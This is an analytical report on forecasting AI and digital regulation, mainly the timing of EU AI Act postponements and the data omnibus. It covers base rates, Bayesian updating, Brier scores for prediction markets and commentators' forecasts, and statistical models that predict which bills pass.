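| Digital Markets Act (DMA) | Conduct of the largest platforms | 2 May 2023 | Yes |
| Data Governance Act | Data sharing | 24 September 2023 | Yes |
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | Online platforms and illegal content | 17 February 2024 | Yes |
| NIS2 | Cybersecurity of essential services | 18 October 2024 | Yes, but most national laws were late |
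| Data Act | Data from connected products, switching cloud provider | 12 September 2025 | Yes |
| AI Act: prohibitions | Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Duties of model developers | 2 August 2025 | Yes |
| AI Act: general date | Transparency and most remaining rules | 2 August 2026 | Yes, with four extra months for marking by existing generators |
| AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | Hiring, credit and similar uses | 2 August 2026 | No, moved by 16 months |
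| AI Act: high-risk AI in products | Medical devices, toys and others | 2 August 2027 | No, moved by 12 months |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of connected products | 11 December 2027 | Not yet due |

The Cyber Resilience Act's main date is still in the future, so it can't yet be classed as postponed or on time. If a law counts as postponed when legislators delayed the start of a central block of its duties, only the AI Act qualifies among the other seven laws. The raw rate is therefore 1 in 7, or 14%.

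A raw rate from seven cases is unreliable. In October 2025 it would have been 0 in 6, and nobody should have concluded that a postponement was impossible. A common remedy is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case of each outcome before dividing. For *k* postponed laws out of *n*, the estimate is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2):

- raw rate: 1 / 7 = 14%
- corrected rate: (1 + 1) / (7 + 2) = 2 / 9 = 22%

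The rule follows from treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible before looking at any cases. Under the same assumption, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between about 5% and 47%. The data therefore rule out the idea that most major digital laws get postponed, but little else.

The correction would have been useful in 2025. With no postponements in six laws, it gives a 1 in 8 chance of a postponement, or about 12%. That is a reasonable starting estimate, which a company could then raise on learning that the standards were late and that governments were asking for a delay.

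One could instead count each application date in the table separately. Eleven dates have arrived or moved, and the EU moved two of them, so the corrected rate is 3 / 13, or 23%, almost the same as before. But this count overstates the evidence, because the same negotiators moved both dates in the same law. Splitting only the AI Act into parts also gives it more weight than the other laws.

All three of the AI Act documents discussed above were late, so the same formula gives an 80% chance that the next one will be late too ((3 + 1) / (3 + 2)). Even allowing for the tiny sample, late guidance is a much safer bet than a moved deadline.

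### Postponed laws outside the digital field

The digital list is short, so it is tempting to add other EU laws. Four postponed laws come up repeatedly.

The deforestation regulation requires companies to show that products such as coffee, cocoa and palm oil do not come from recently cleared forest. It was due to apply to larger companies from 30 December 2024. Legislators postponed this to 30 December 2025. They then postponed it again to 30 December 2026, as the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments in the implementation* sets out. Individuals and the smallest companies have until 30 June 2027. One reason for the second delay was that the IT system for filing the required statements needed work. The December 2026 date was still in place when Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) appeared at the end of October.

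Two of the others are sustainability laws, which the EU postponed in April 2025 with a single "stop-the-clock" directive. The first requires companies to report on sustainability. The directive gave a second group of large companies, which had been due to publish reports in 2026, two more years. The second requires very large companies to check their suppliers for human rights and environmental harm. The directive moved that law's start from July 2027 to July 2028, and a deal in December 2025 moved it again to July 2029.

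The fourth is the medical devices regulation. Devices certified under the older rules could stay on the market only until May 2024, and the bodies that issue new certificates lacked the capacity to recertify them all in time. In March 2023 the EU extended the transition to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

With these four included, 5 of the 11 laws were postponed, and the corrected rate doubles to 46%. That figure is too high, since the four are on the list because the EU postponed them. A fair comparison would also include laws that started on time, which few people remember. The EU's rules on foreign subsidies began to apply in July 2023, reporting under its carbon border levy began that October, and its general product safety rules started in December 2024, all as planned. Adding those three lowers the rate to 38%, and a complete list of EU laws would probably lower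 it much further.

| Laws counted | Postponed | Total | Raw rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital laws, general application date only | 0 | 7 | 0% | 11% |
| Digital laws, any central block of duties | 1 | 7 | 14% | 22% |
| Plus four postponed non-digital laws | 5 | 11 | 45% | 46% |
| Plus three non-digital laws that started on time | 5 | 14 | 36% | 38% |

### Which cases people remember

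The digital list also has a selection problem, because it consists of famous laws. A less famous case is a set of cybersecurity requirements for connected devices, which the Commission adopted under the Radio Equipment Directive. They were due to apply from 1 August 2024, but the Commission moved the date to 1 August 2025 because the harmonised standards were not ready. Something very similar happened with the AI Act two years later. Adding this case to the seven laws raises the corrected rate from 22% to 30%.

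Some laws that applied on time are forgotten too. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, on IT risks in finance, applied on schedule in January 2025, and the European Media Freedom Act did so that August. With these two included, the rate of delay is 3 / 12, or 25%. Forecasters will overestimate the rate if they remember only the postponements and underestimate it if they remember only the big platform laws.

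The forgotten device rules, like those on medical devices, deforestation and AI, seem to have been postponed because companies depended on something from public authorities or standards bodies that was not ready. Late standards are therefore a useful warning sign, but they are not enough to predict a postponement. The code for general-purpose models was late, and the rules for those models still applied on schedule. The NIS2 deadline also stayed in place when most governments missed it.

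### Politics since 2024

Most of these postponements are recent. The Commission formed after the June 2024 European elections made simplification one of its main aims, and in February 2025 it published a plan called *A simpler and faster Europe*. The five digital laws in the table with main dates before December 2024, when that Commission took office, all started on time. Of the two with later dates, the Data Act kept its date and the AI Act's high-risk rules were postponed. The corrected postponement rates are 1 / 7, or 14%, for the earlier group and 2 / 4, or 50%, for the later one.

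A rate based on two laws isn't very reliable, but the average since 2016 probably understates the current chance of a postponement. Politics doesn't fully explain the delays, since the medical devices delay came well before the elections and the outgoing Commission proposed the first deforestation delay. For a digital law due in the next few years, a forecaster with no other information could defend a starting estimate between about 20% and 50%.

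The methane regulation suggests that the EU is still willing to postpone deadlines. It requires energy importers and producers to measure and limit leaks of methane, a strong greenhouse gas. Members of the European Parliament voted 341 to 225 on 22 October 2026 to seek three more years for many imports, according to EconoTimes' *EU Parliament Backs Three-Year Delay to Methane Rules for Energy Imports* (2026). They approved a deal with the Council on 26 November, according to Votemap's *Deferral of obligations under the Methane Emissions Regulation*, an AI-written summary. The count above excludes this case because the approved deal is not yet a published law.

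### Partial delays

A yes-or-no count includes the AI Act as a postponed law, although its general application date did not change. If only general application dates count, the EU has postponed none of the seven digital laws, and the corrected rate falls to 11%.

The non-digital cases are just as mixed. The first group of companies under the sustainability reporting law had to publish their reports in 2025 as planned, while the next group got two more years. If Votemap's summary of the methane deal is right, the duty to show that imported fuel meets equivalent monitoring standards would start in May 2030 instead of January 2027. Companies would get two more years to report how much methane their production releases, but only one more year to meet the limit on it.

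The length of a delay can matter to a company as much as whether there is one. A four-month extension for marking AI-generated images may cover one product release, while 16 months for a hiring tool can change a development plan. In the table of laws, the 16-month delay would count as a postponement and the four-month one would get a passing mention. An importer that had prepared for the deforestation rules due at the end of 2024 got two one-year extensions, each confirmed by a law published a week before the deadline.

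## Estimating the chance that one rule changes by one date

A company needs the probability that one bill will pass by one date, which it can't read directly from a base rate for a whole class of laws. On 29 April 2026, hours after the talks on the AI omnibus collapsed, a seller of CV-sorting software needed to know how likely it was that the high-risk rules would still apply to it on 2 August. The starting estimate of 20% to 50% for the postponement of a digital law was no longer much use, because both legislators already supported the new dates. The main uncertainty was whether they could finish the law in time.

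### Writing a question that events can settle

A good forecasting question specifies the duty, the event and the date, as in "Will a regulation that postpones the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems appear in the Official Journal and enter into force before 2 August 2026?" Anyone can check the answer in the Official Journal, whereas people could still disagree afterwards about the answer to "Will the AI Act be delayed?" The answer to the more specific question was yes. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the law entered into force on 27 July.

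A rule change can be agreed months before it is in force. The omnibus was agreed on 7 May, but the text still needed formal adoption and publication, as Bracy noted in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Because it would enter into force three days after publication, it had to be published by 29 July to be in force before 2 August.

One set of odds from the time shows how much the wording matters. On 29 April, Schawinski (2026), in *EU AI Act Omnibus*, a blog post for the compliance company Modulos, gave four scenarios:

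- a deal in May and publication in July: about 50%;
- a deal in the third quarter, after the old deadline had passed without a postponement: about 25%;
- a split, with the dispute over regulated products moved to a separate file and the rest adopted: about 15%;
- stalemate, with no deal before 2 August: about 10%.

On these figures, the chance of an agreement by the end of September was between 75% and 90%, depending on when a split deal would have come. The chance of a postponement in force before 2 August was only 50% to 65%. A manager who used the first estimate to plan for a postponement before 2 August would have been far too confident. The second and fourth scenarios also overlap, because a deal in late August would fit both. Including a date in each scenario would have prevented the overlap.

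### Multiplying the steps

A bill has to pass several steps before it takes effect, and it is easier to judge them one at a time. The probability of each step should assume that the earlier ones have succeeded. For the AI omnibus on 29 April, the steps might look like this:

1. Negotiators reach a deal by early June: 75%.
2. The Parliament and the Council both approve it by early July, given a deal: 95%.
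3. The EU publishes it in time to take effect before 2 August, given both approvals: 95%.

The chance of all three is 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 68%. The inputs are illustrative and chosen with hindsight, so the result does not show that anyone could have forecast the outcome this well. A useful check is Schawinski's slightly lower range of 50% to 65%, which he published before the outcome was known.

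The first step was the least certain. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported that talks would resume in May, and only one big dispute was left. If negotiators had time for two more rounds and each had an even chance of success, the chance of a deal would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%.

The later steps were much less likely to fail. Only about 2% of deals in the previous parliamentary term had run into trouble in the Council, and the Parliament's negotiators had a broad majority behind them. After the deal was reached, the two responsible committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). A forecaster could then reasonably have put the chance that the full Parliament would approve it at 98% or more.

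But the steps are not independent of the calendar. The EU took 78 days to get from the deal of 7 May to publication. At that pace, a deal on 5 June would have led to publication on 22 August, so 95% is too generous for the final steps after a late deal. The legislators can go faster when they have to: they published the second deforestation delay less than a month after agreeing on it. One way to allow for this is to treat the two rounds separately:

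- deal in mid-May: 0.50 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.45
- deal in early June: 0.25 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.18

The total is then 63% instead of 68%.

The calculation also leaves out other routes to a postponement. If the main talks had failed again, legislators might have passed the new dates alone, as in Schawinski's split scenario. If they had a one-in-five chance of doing that in time, this route adds 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 and brings the total back to 68%. A few percentage points matter little here, because the company needed to know only that a postponement was more likely than not and that the old deadline still had roughly a one-in-three chance of taking effect.

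Splitting the path to a rule change into many small steps can make the estimate misleadingly low. Seven steps at 95% each give about 70%, even if nobody can name a realistic way for most of them to fail. If committee approval makes approval by the full Parliament almost certain, the second vote should get 99% rather than 95%.

### Why a constant monthly rate misleads

A simpler method would convert the average time it takes to pass an EU law into a monthly chance of completion. If laws take 17 months on average, one might assume a 1-in-17 chance each month. The chance of completion within any three months is then 1 − (16/17)³, or about 17%.

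For the AI omnibus, an estimate of 17% would have been too high for the first three months after the proposal, when neither legislator had a negotiating mandate and the chance was close to zero. In the last three months before August, the chance was several times higher than 17%.

The chance of a deal rises near a deadline because holding out becomes riskier. In February, a negotiator who refused to compromise on machinery lost little, since there was time to try again. By May, another refusal could have brought the high-risk rules into force on a date that both institutions wanted to move. Each side could also be more confident by then that the other had made its best offer. Bracy reported that the approaching date put significant pressure on the negotiators.

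A second deadline also encouraged a quick agreement. Oliver Belitz of the law firm Bird & Bird wrote in an article for Conventus Law that Cyprus, which chaired the Council until 30 June, wanted to finish the file before Ireland took over. Kirpsza cites a 2013 study by Klüver and Sagarzazu, which found that the EU makes decisions faster towards the end of a Council presidency.

A deadline makes agreement more likely only if missing it hurts the people who have to agree. An opponent of the postponement could have got what they wanted by letting the talks run past August. The practical deadline for a deal comes well before the legal one, because the votes, legal checks and publication take weeks. A forecaster should count back from the last useful publication date to find the practical deadline, and expect the chance of success to fall quickly after it.

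### Updating on political news

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. An 80% probability is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

odds after the news = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the news if the postponement will come in time, divided by the probability of the same news if it will not come in time. News that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast.

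The table applies the rule to the Commission's July 2025 denial and the failed April 2026 trilogue. The last row is an invented comparison, and all the percentages are illustrative.

| News | Probability before | Chance of this news if a postponement comes in time | Chance of this news if it does not | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission denies a "stop the clock" | 30% | 90% | 98% | 28% |
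| Trilogue fails, but both mandates contain the new dates | 80% | 40% | 80% | 67% |
| Trilogue fails because one side rejects the new dates | 80% | 10% | 80% | 33% |

The denial had little effect on the estimate because a spokesperson would almost certainly have issued it even if officials were planning a postponement but weren't ready to announce it. The deadline was still binding, and admitting that a delay was under discussion would have encouraged companies to stop preparing before anyone had decided anything.

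Someone who thought that officials planning a delay would deny it only 20% of the time would have cut the forecast from 30% to 8%. That is a large mistake that comes from treating a statement about current law as a prediction. The hints in the spokesperson's other answers were more informative. If those hints were twice as likely when a delay was coming, they should have raised the probability from 28% to about 44%.

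The failed trilogue made the law less likely to arrive on time, since it used up time and showed that neither side would easily give way. In *AI Omnibus Trilogue Underway*, published before the session, the law firm Ropes & Gray thought a deal was possible on 28 April and expected formal adoption by July. But negotiators often fail in one round and settle in the next, so this failure would have been fairly likely even if the law were going to arrive on time.

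The dates that both mandates shared made a later deal more likely, but they did not guarantee a postponement. Belitz pointed out that negotiators treat nothing as agreed until everything is agreed, and he advised companies to plan for August and treat any relief as a bonus. A company could follow that advice and still believe that a postponement was more likely than not, because the right plan also depends on the consequences of preparing too early or too late. Casovan, in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, saw a possible path to a simpler agreement in mid-May and called whether to stop planning for an extension a "complicated" question.

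Forecasters can easily count the same news twice. The 75% estimate for a deal, made on 29 April, already reflects the failed trilogue, so cutting the resulting 68% because the talks failed would count the failure again. Similarly, five articles about one collapsed meeting are one piece of evidence.

### Forecasting the text

A company also needs to forecast what the law will contain if it passes. The two negotiating mandates are the best guide. The text is nearly settled where they agree. Where they differ, the final text usually falls somewhere between them.

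Agreement on the high-risk dates was visible even before the mandates. IAPP columnist Isabelle Roccia noted at the time that a Council draft of 23 January and a draft report in the Parliament of 5 February both replaced the Commission's flexible start with the same fixed dates. She cautiously suggested that the two institutions might prevail over the Commission, and they did. In February, a company could therefore have been fairly sure that any postponement for CV-sorting software would run to 2 December 2027, but quite unsure whether there would be a postponement.

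The grace period for marking AI-generated content was a simple disagreement over dates. The Council wanted existing generators to comply by 2 February 2027, and the Parliament wanted them to comply by 2 November 2026. They settled on 2 December 2026. An illustrative forecast in April might have given 15% to the Parliament's date, 20% to the Council's, 60% to a date in between and 5% to a date outside the range. An engineering team would have done well to plan for November, since it could not have known the exact compromise.

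Disputes over structure can also end in compromise. In the dispute over product laws, only machinery moved. Schawinski had guessed on 29 April that the compromise would either split the products or leave part of the problem to delegated acts, and the final deal did both.

One exception is a choice with no middle option, where one side has to win, perhaps in return for a concession elsewhere. Another is when talks run so long that a proposed date is no longer practical. Slides for an IAPP session, *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, show that the Parliament wanted the ban on sexual deepfakes to apply from 1 August 2026. The law entered into force only five days before that, and the ban applies from 2 December instead.

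The Commission's proposal is a weaker guide to the outcome than either mandate, because the Commission does not vote on the final law. For example, its plan to drop registration for systems exempt from the high-risk rules failed. A forecaster who averaged all three positions would have given the Commission's too much weight.

### When the data omnibus might pass

EU laws agreed at first reading take 17 months on average. Counting from the proposal date of 19 November 2025, that gives about 19 April 2027, which is far too early. *EU lawmakers target February 2027 for vote on digital simplification laws* (Tar, 2026) reported in March 2026 that the Parliament's internal timeline put the committee vote in February 2027, with trilogues to follow. An April date would leave about two months for the trilogues, final votes and publication of a broad and disputed law.

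Averages based only on completed laws underestimate how long laws take because they leave out the slowest ones. If five laws proposed on the same day take 10, 14, 18, 30 and 48 months, the three completed within two years average 14 months, while all five average 24. Kirpsza's data have this limitation because they include a proposal from 2008 only if it passed by the end of 2009.

The time a law has already been pending also affects the estimate. In the imaginary group, a law still unfinished after 13 months can't be the one that took ten, and the remaining four average 27.5 months. The data omnibus has been pending for more than a year, so the quick cases that lower the EU average no longer apply to it. The 23-month median for major digital laws would move the estimate to October 2027, but that median also covers only laws that passed.

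Official timetables tend to be optimistic. iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* gave 26 June 2026 as the date for the Council's vote on its data omnibus mandate. The Council did not agree on the mandate until 21 October, almost four months later. The Parliament's February target now looks doubtful too, because its talks have paused and no legal deadline forces a compromise.

As of December 2026, the same three steps can produce a rough forecast of whether the data omnibus will be in force by the end of a given year, regardless of when its provisions start to apply. The inputs are judgements made without hindsight.

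| Step | In force by end of 2027 | In force by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament adopts its mandate | 65% by end of April 2027 | 90% by end of 2027 |
| Deal, given both mandates | 45% by mid-October 2027 | 80% by mid-October 2028 |
| Final votes, publication and entry into force, given a deal | 85% | 97% |
| All three | 25% | 70% |

On these figures, the law has about an even chance of being in force by the middle of 2028, and perhaps a 1% chance of being in force by the end of April 2027. The remaining 30% covers both a law that arrives after 2028 and no law at all, and a company may want to forecast these separately. The estimate for 2027 depends heavily on the Parliament. If it adopts a mandate in February as planned, the first step is complete and the estimate rises from 25% to at least 38%. If it still has no mandate in June, a law in 2027 becomes unlikely.

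### What the data omnibus might contain

Only one mandate is available, so a forecast of the text has to include a guess about the other. The Commission's narrower definition of personal data, which White says the EU's data protection authorities also opposed, now needs the Parliament's support and then a concession from the Council. If the Parliament has a 35% chance of supporting it and the Council then has a 40% chance of conceding, the chance of both is 14%. That is too low to justify building a data pipeline that is legal only under the Commission's definition.

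AI training on personal data is a more promising case for companies, but the estimate again depends on how the question is worded. The Commission proposed a new article confirming that developers can rely on legitimate interest. In June 2026, the Council's presidency deleted that article from its draft after ambassadors failed to agree, iubenda reported. The October mandate still allows training on this basis under the GDPR's existing Article 6, with a right for people to object, according to Rudl. The law could therefore easily omit the Commission's article and still let companies rely on legitimate interest, which is what matters to a developer.

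For some smaller provisions, a company can estimate the final rule by looking between the negotiating positions. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission would stop websites from asking for cookie consent again for six months after a refusal. The Council wants four months and would also apply the limit after a user accepts cookies. A final period of four to six months is a sensible guess, unless the Parliament asks for something longer or shorter. It is harder to find a midpoint between one EU portal for security incidents and separate national ones. A company can prepare the contents of its incident reports now, but it has little reason to build a connection to either kind of portal yet.

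## How well AI regulation has been forecast

Probability forecasts about AI laws have usually been right by the time the forecasting question closed, but by then the answer is often nearly public. Companies have to decide months earlier. Forecasts from that stage are harder to find, and some of them were poor.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance that the Parliament adopts a mandate by March scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it does and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

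Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100% to sound confident would raise the expected score to 0.30, which is worse. For a question with more than two possible outcomes, the usual method is to add up the squared gaps for all of them, which makes the worst possible score 2 instead of 1.

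One score proves very little, since a good forecaster who says 70% should be wrong three times in ten. Even if those 70% estimates are exactly right, the forecaster's Brier score beats that of someone who always says 50% by only 0.04 per question on average, and luck moves each score by much more. The lead reaches twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck, after about 84 independent questions. Nobody seems to have scored that many forecasts of AI laws, and many of the existing questions are about the same few bills, so they aren't independent.

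### The EU AI Act

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts into a community forecast. In December 2021, PhilippSchoenegger (2021) asked its users, *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* The answer was 21 May 2024, when the Council gave its final approval. The last community forecast, from 55 people, was 30 May, which was nine days off. But the Parliament had approved the final text in March, so only a formal step remained. The forecast from the end of 2022 would be a much better test of whether the site could have helped a company plan.

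The same goes for *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), which opened in October 2023. The answer was far from certain then, and in November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, which the final text calls general-purpose models. Negotiators agreed on such rules in December, but the question stayed open until July 2024. It closed at 99%, with 92 forecasters, about seven months after the deal had settled the answer.

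Readers can sometimes work out earlier forecasts from the published scores. Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) concerned publication in the Official Journal before 25 May 2024. The EU published the Act on 12 July. The crowd of 40 closed at 16%, which gives a Brier score of 0.03. But the top forecaster beat the typical participant by 0.98 on the site's scale, which runs from 0 to 2. The typical participant must therefore have averaged 0.98 or worse, which is the score for putting about 70% on the wrong answer (2 × 0.7² = 0.98). For much of the five months, then, most participants seem to have expected publication by late May. They may have confused publication with the Council's approval, which came four days before the cut-off.

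Metaculus' "baseline score" allows a similar calculation. It averages a forecast's performance over the life of a question. Always forecasting 50% scores 0, and a perfect forecast scores 100. If the event happens, a constant forecast of *p* scores 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*).

The Metaculus question *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) was open from 3 to 16 June. The final forecast from 33 people was 62%, and the Parliament adopted the mandate on 14 June. The baseline score of 36.6 matches a constant forecast of about 64%, so the forecast probably did not move much as the vote approached. The crowd was too cautious, because the full Parliament rarely stops a committee's mandate. The main risk was that the vote would slip to a later session.

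Forecasters did worse on an older Metaculus question, *Will the European Parliament pass rules granting AI personhood, among other provisions?* The final forecast from 26 forecasters was 25%, and the answer was yes. The baseline score was −142.4, equivalent to a constant forecast of about 19%, so the crowd had been more sceptical earlier. The title is misleading, because the question seems to refer to a 2017 resolution in which the Parliament asked the Commission to consider a legal status for robots. The resolution was not binding, so a company that read "yes" as a new law would have been wrong.

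Insiders do not necessarily forecast better. During the negotiations on the original Act, the parliamentary adviser Kai Zenner saw "a 50-50 chance" that it would pass before the 2024 European elections, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act negotiations face tight timeline ahead of EU elections*. It passed in time. His forecast scores 0.25, the same as a coin flip, although he may have been right that it was a close call.

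No large forecasting site seems to have attracted many forecasters to a question on the 2026 postponement of the high-risk rules, so a company that wanted an outside estimate of the odds had to rely on commentators.

### Two state bills

American state bills have attracted more forecasters. California's SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Forecasters had debated the odds of a veto in an online discussion, *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*. The person who started it pointed out that California governors veto only about 15% of bills. One reply put the chance at 80%, arguing that Newsom would not want to anger large technology companies or Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, who had publicly opposed the bill. Another reply said 60%.

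With hindsight, the 15% base rate scores 0.72, the 50% estimate 0.25 and the 80% estimate 0.04, where lower is better. The base rate did badly because it covers all bills that reach a governor, and most of those are uncontroversial. Anyone using it should at least have checked how often governors veto bills that a national leader of their own party opposes.

Traders later moved towards a veto. On Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. In *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, 35 traders put the chance of a veto at 77%. Another Manifold market, which mirrored a question from Metaculus, put the chance of the bill becoming law at 23%, leaving a 77% chance that it would not. Because traders on the same site set both prices, their agreement is weaker evidence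 than agreement between separate sites would be. Some trades also don't reflect what the trader believes. One participant in the earlier discussion described his position as largely "an emotional hedge", a bet that would pay off if the result disappointed him.

New York's RAISE Act, another safety bill for advanced models, shows how much a market can swing. The legislature passed it in June 2025. On Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026*, the price for "has become law" was 63% with 19 traders, 70% with 26 and 43% with 32. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a post urging readers to support the bill, reported a price of 80% on 8 December. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). The 80% price has a Brier score of 0.04, and the 43% price has a score of 0.32.

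Forecasts on a second platform, Good Judgment Open, were just as unstable. The estimated probability that the bill would become law by early February 2026 jumped from 31% to 59% in a single day, so a manager planning for the more likely outcome would have made opposite plans before and after the jump.

It was also unclear what the traders were betting on. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported on 11 December that the governor wanted to replace the bill's text with a near copy of SB 53, a California law from earlier that year. The market's creator then ruled that a near-verbatim replacement would count as "not approved by the legislature", even though New York would still have a new AI law. After the signing, he sold his own shares to avoid a conflict of interest and asked two AI models whether the final text was still the same bill. Both answered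 yes, and he settled the market on 9 January. The market price covered only whether the bill would become law, so a developer would have needed a separate forecast of what the law would require.

### Federal law in the United States

Crowds were right that Congress would not pass a general AI law in 2025. On Metaculus, 162 people put the chance of a federal bill regulating AI before 2026 at 2% and later at 1%. Participants in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* lowered their estimate from 4% in May 2025 to 1% in mid-December. Kalshi, a real-money market, still had a similar question at 6%, according to Quiver Quantitative.

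Forecasts of 1% and 6% differ little in Brier score if the event doesn't happen (0.0001 and 0.0036). The gap could matter more to a company, because a 6% chance of an expensive surprise may justify a contingency plan. One likely reason for the higher price is that traders have little incentive to correct it, since betting against a 6% chance ties up 94 cents to earn six.

| Question | Forecast | People | Outcome | Brier score |
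|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament adopts its AI Act mandate by mid-June 2023 | 62% | 33 | Yes | 0.14 |
| AI Act published before 25 May 2024 | 16% at the close | 40 | No | 0.03 |
| AI Act covers foundation models | 99% at the close | 92 | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | 77% | 35 | Yes | 0.05 |
| RAISE Act becomes law by January 2026 | 43% to 80% | About 30 | Yes | 0.32 to 0.04 |
| US federal AI law before 2026 | 1% | 162 | No | 0.0001 |

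Averaging the last column would be misleading because the two near-perfect scores come from questions with obvious answers, and adding more such questions would make any forecaster look highly accurate.

The record on preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state AI rules, is smaller still. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* drew 61 traders and resolved no after the Senate dropped the provision from a budget bill. One trader had explained that others were overrating its chances because the Senate's budget rules were likely to require 60 votes, which its supporters did not have. In that case, knowing the procedure was more useful than following the political mood. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, which is still open, was priced at 38% with six traders and later at 24% with 13.

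### How much money stands behind a price

A price set by six traders deserves little weight. Real-money markets on AI law are often thinly traded too. Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill?* shows $554,000 in trades by 519 people on Polymarket, another real-money site, which makes it one of the busiest markets on any AI bill. Struct's *US enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* shows a similar number of traders on Polymarket but only $110,000 in trades. ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* (2026) reported that a Kalshi question about AI regulation by the end of 2026 had drawn just $7,123 by June.

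In a thinly traded market, a price move caused by a single order can be mistaken for a response to news. BetaPoly's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* gave a price of 27% for Polymarket's question on whether the US will enact an AI safety law before 2027. Orrery's *The market moved* described a seven-point fall to 23% in one day as "decisive" and suggested that traders might be reacting to new information, but the volume it listed was only $151.51. Miller's *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (2026) reported that the price was 13% by 30 May 2026, on about $99,000 of trading since November. A compliance team that changed its plans every time this price moved by seven points would mostly have been reacting to noise.

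### A commentator's forecast, scored

After the AI omnibus talks collapsed on 28 April 2026, the compliance company Modulos published odds on four outcomes. The quick deal happened, on 7 May, with publication in July as the company had described. Modulos' *Is the EU AI Act Delayed?* (2026) therefore scores as follows:

| Outcome | Forecast | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick deal in May | 30% | Yes | 0.4900 |
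| Late deal, after the August deadline | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| Split deal, with product rules handled separately | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| No deal before 2 August | 30% | No | 0.0900 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.6650 |

Giving each outcome 25% would have scored 0.75, so the forecast was slightly better than an uninformed guess. It also correctly predicted the form of the compromise on product rules, as did Schawinski's post.

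The forecast beat equal odds on the four scenarios but did worse on the question that mattered most to companies, which was whether a postponement would be in force before 2 August. Even if every split deal had become law in time, its odds imply at most a 45% chance of that. This scores 0.30, worse than the 0.25 for a coin flip, so the forecast could mislead a company that needed a yes-or-no answer.

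Schawinski's odds from the previous section, 50% for a quick deal and 10% for a stalemate, appeared on the same company's blog with the same date. They score 0.345. The later article gives 10% as the risk of no deal "before the trilogue", but Schawinski published that figure after the talks had failed. So the company tripled its estimate without any major new event, apparently because it gave more weight to signs such as a cancelled press conference.

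Modulos sells compliance software and services, and its article ends by inviting readers to book a call. That offer is more attractive if the old deadline is more likely to hold. This does not prove that Modulos skewed its odds, and its main advice, to do the work that every scenario requires, was reasonable under either set of odds. But the article also says that Lithuania would take over the Council presidency in July, when it was Ireland's turn, and a later update gives the new high-risk deadline as 2 August 2027, which matches neither of the agreed dates. These small, easily checked errors are a fair reason to trust the article's harder judgements a little less.

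### Models that predict which bills pass

Researchers have also tried to predict legislation with statistics. *Predicting and understanding law-making with word vectors and an ensemble model* (Nay, 2017) is the largest test, covering almost 70,000 bills introduced in the US Congress from 2001 to 2015. Congress enacted 2,513 of them, or about 3.6%. Nay trained the models on earlier Congresses, predicted which bills in the next one would become law, and repeated this up to the 113th Congress. This is a much fairer test than using the years a model learned from.

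Nay compared two models for predicting whether a bill would become law, one based on the bill's wording and the other on its context, such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party. Context predicted better when a bill had just been introduced, while wording did better with the latest version of the text and data. Combining the two worked best at both stages. A company therefore learns more early on from who is backing a bill than from its clauses. Later versions are more informative partly because legislators bother to revise bills that have a chance of passing.

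High accuracy is easy to achieve when few bills become law. If 36 of 1,000 bills pass, someone who predicts that every bill will fail is right 96.4% of the time, but the prediction doesn't help anyone identify the bills likely to pass. Suppose a model lists 50 bills as likely to pass, of which 25 do, and misses the other 11 laws. It makes 25 + 11 = 36 mistakes, so its accuracy is also 96.4%. But a bill on its list has a 50% chance of passing, compared with about 1% for a bill off the list, so a company watching several hundred bills would pay for the list.

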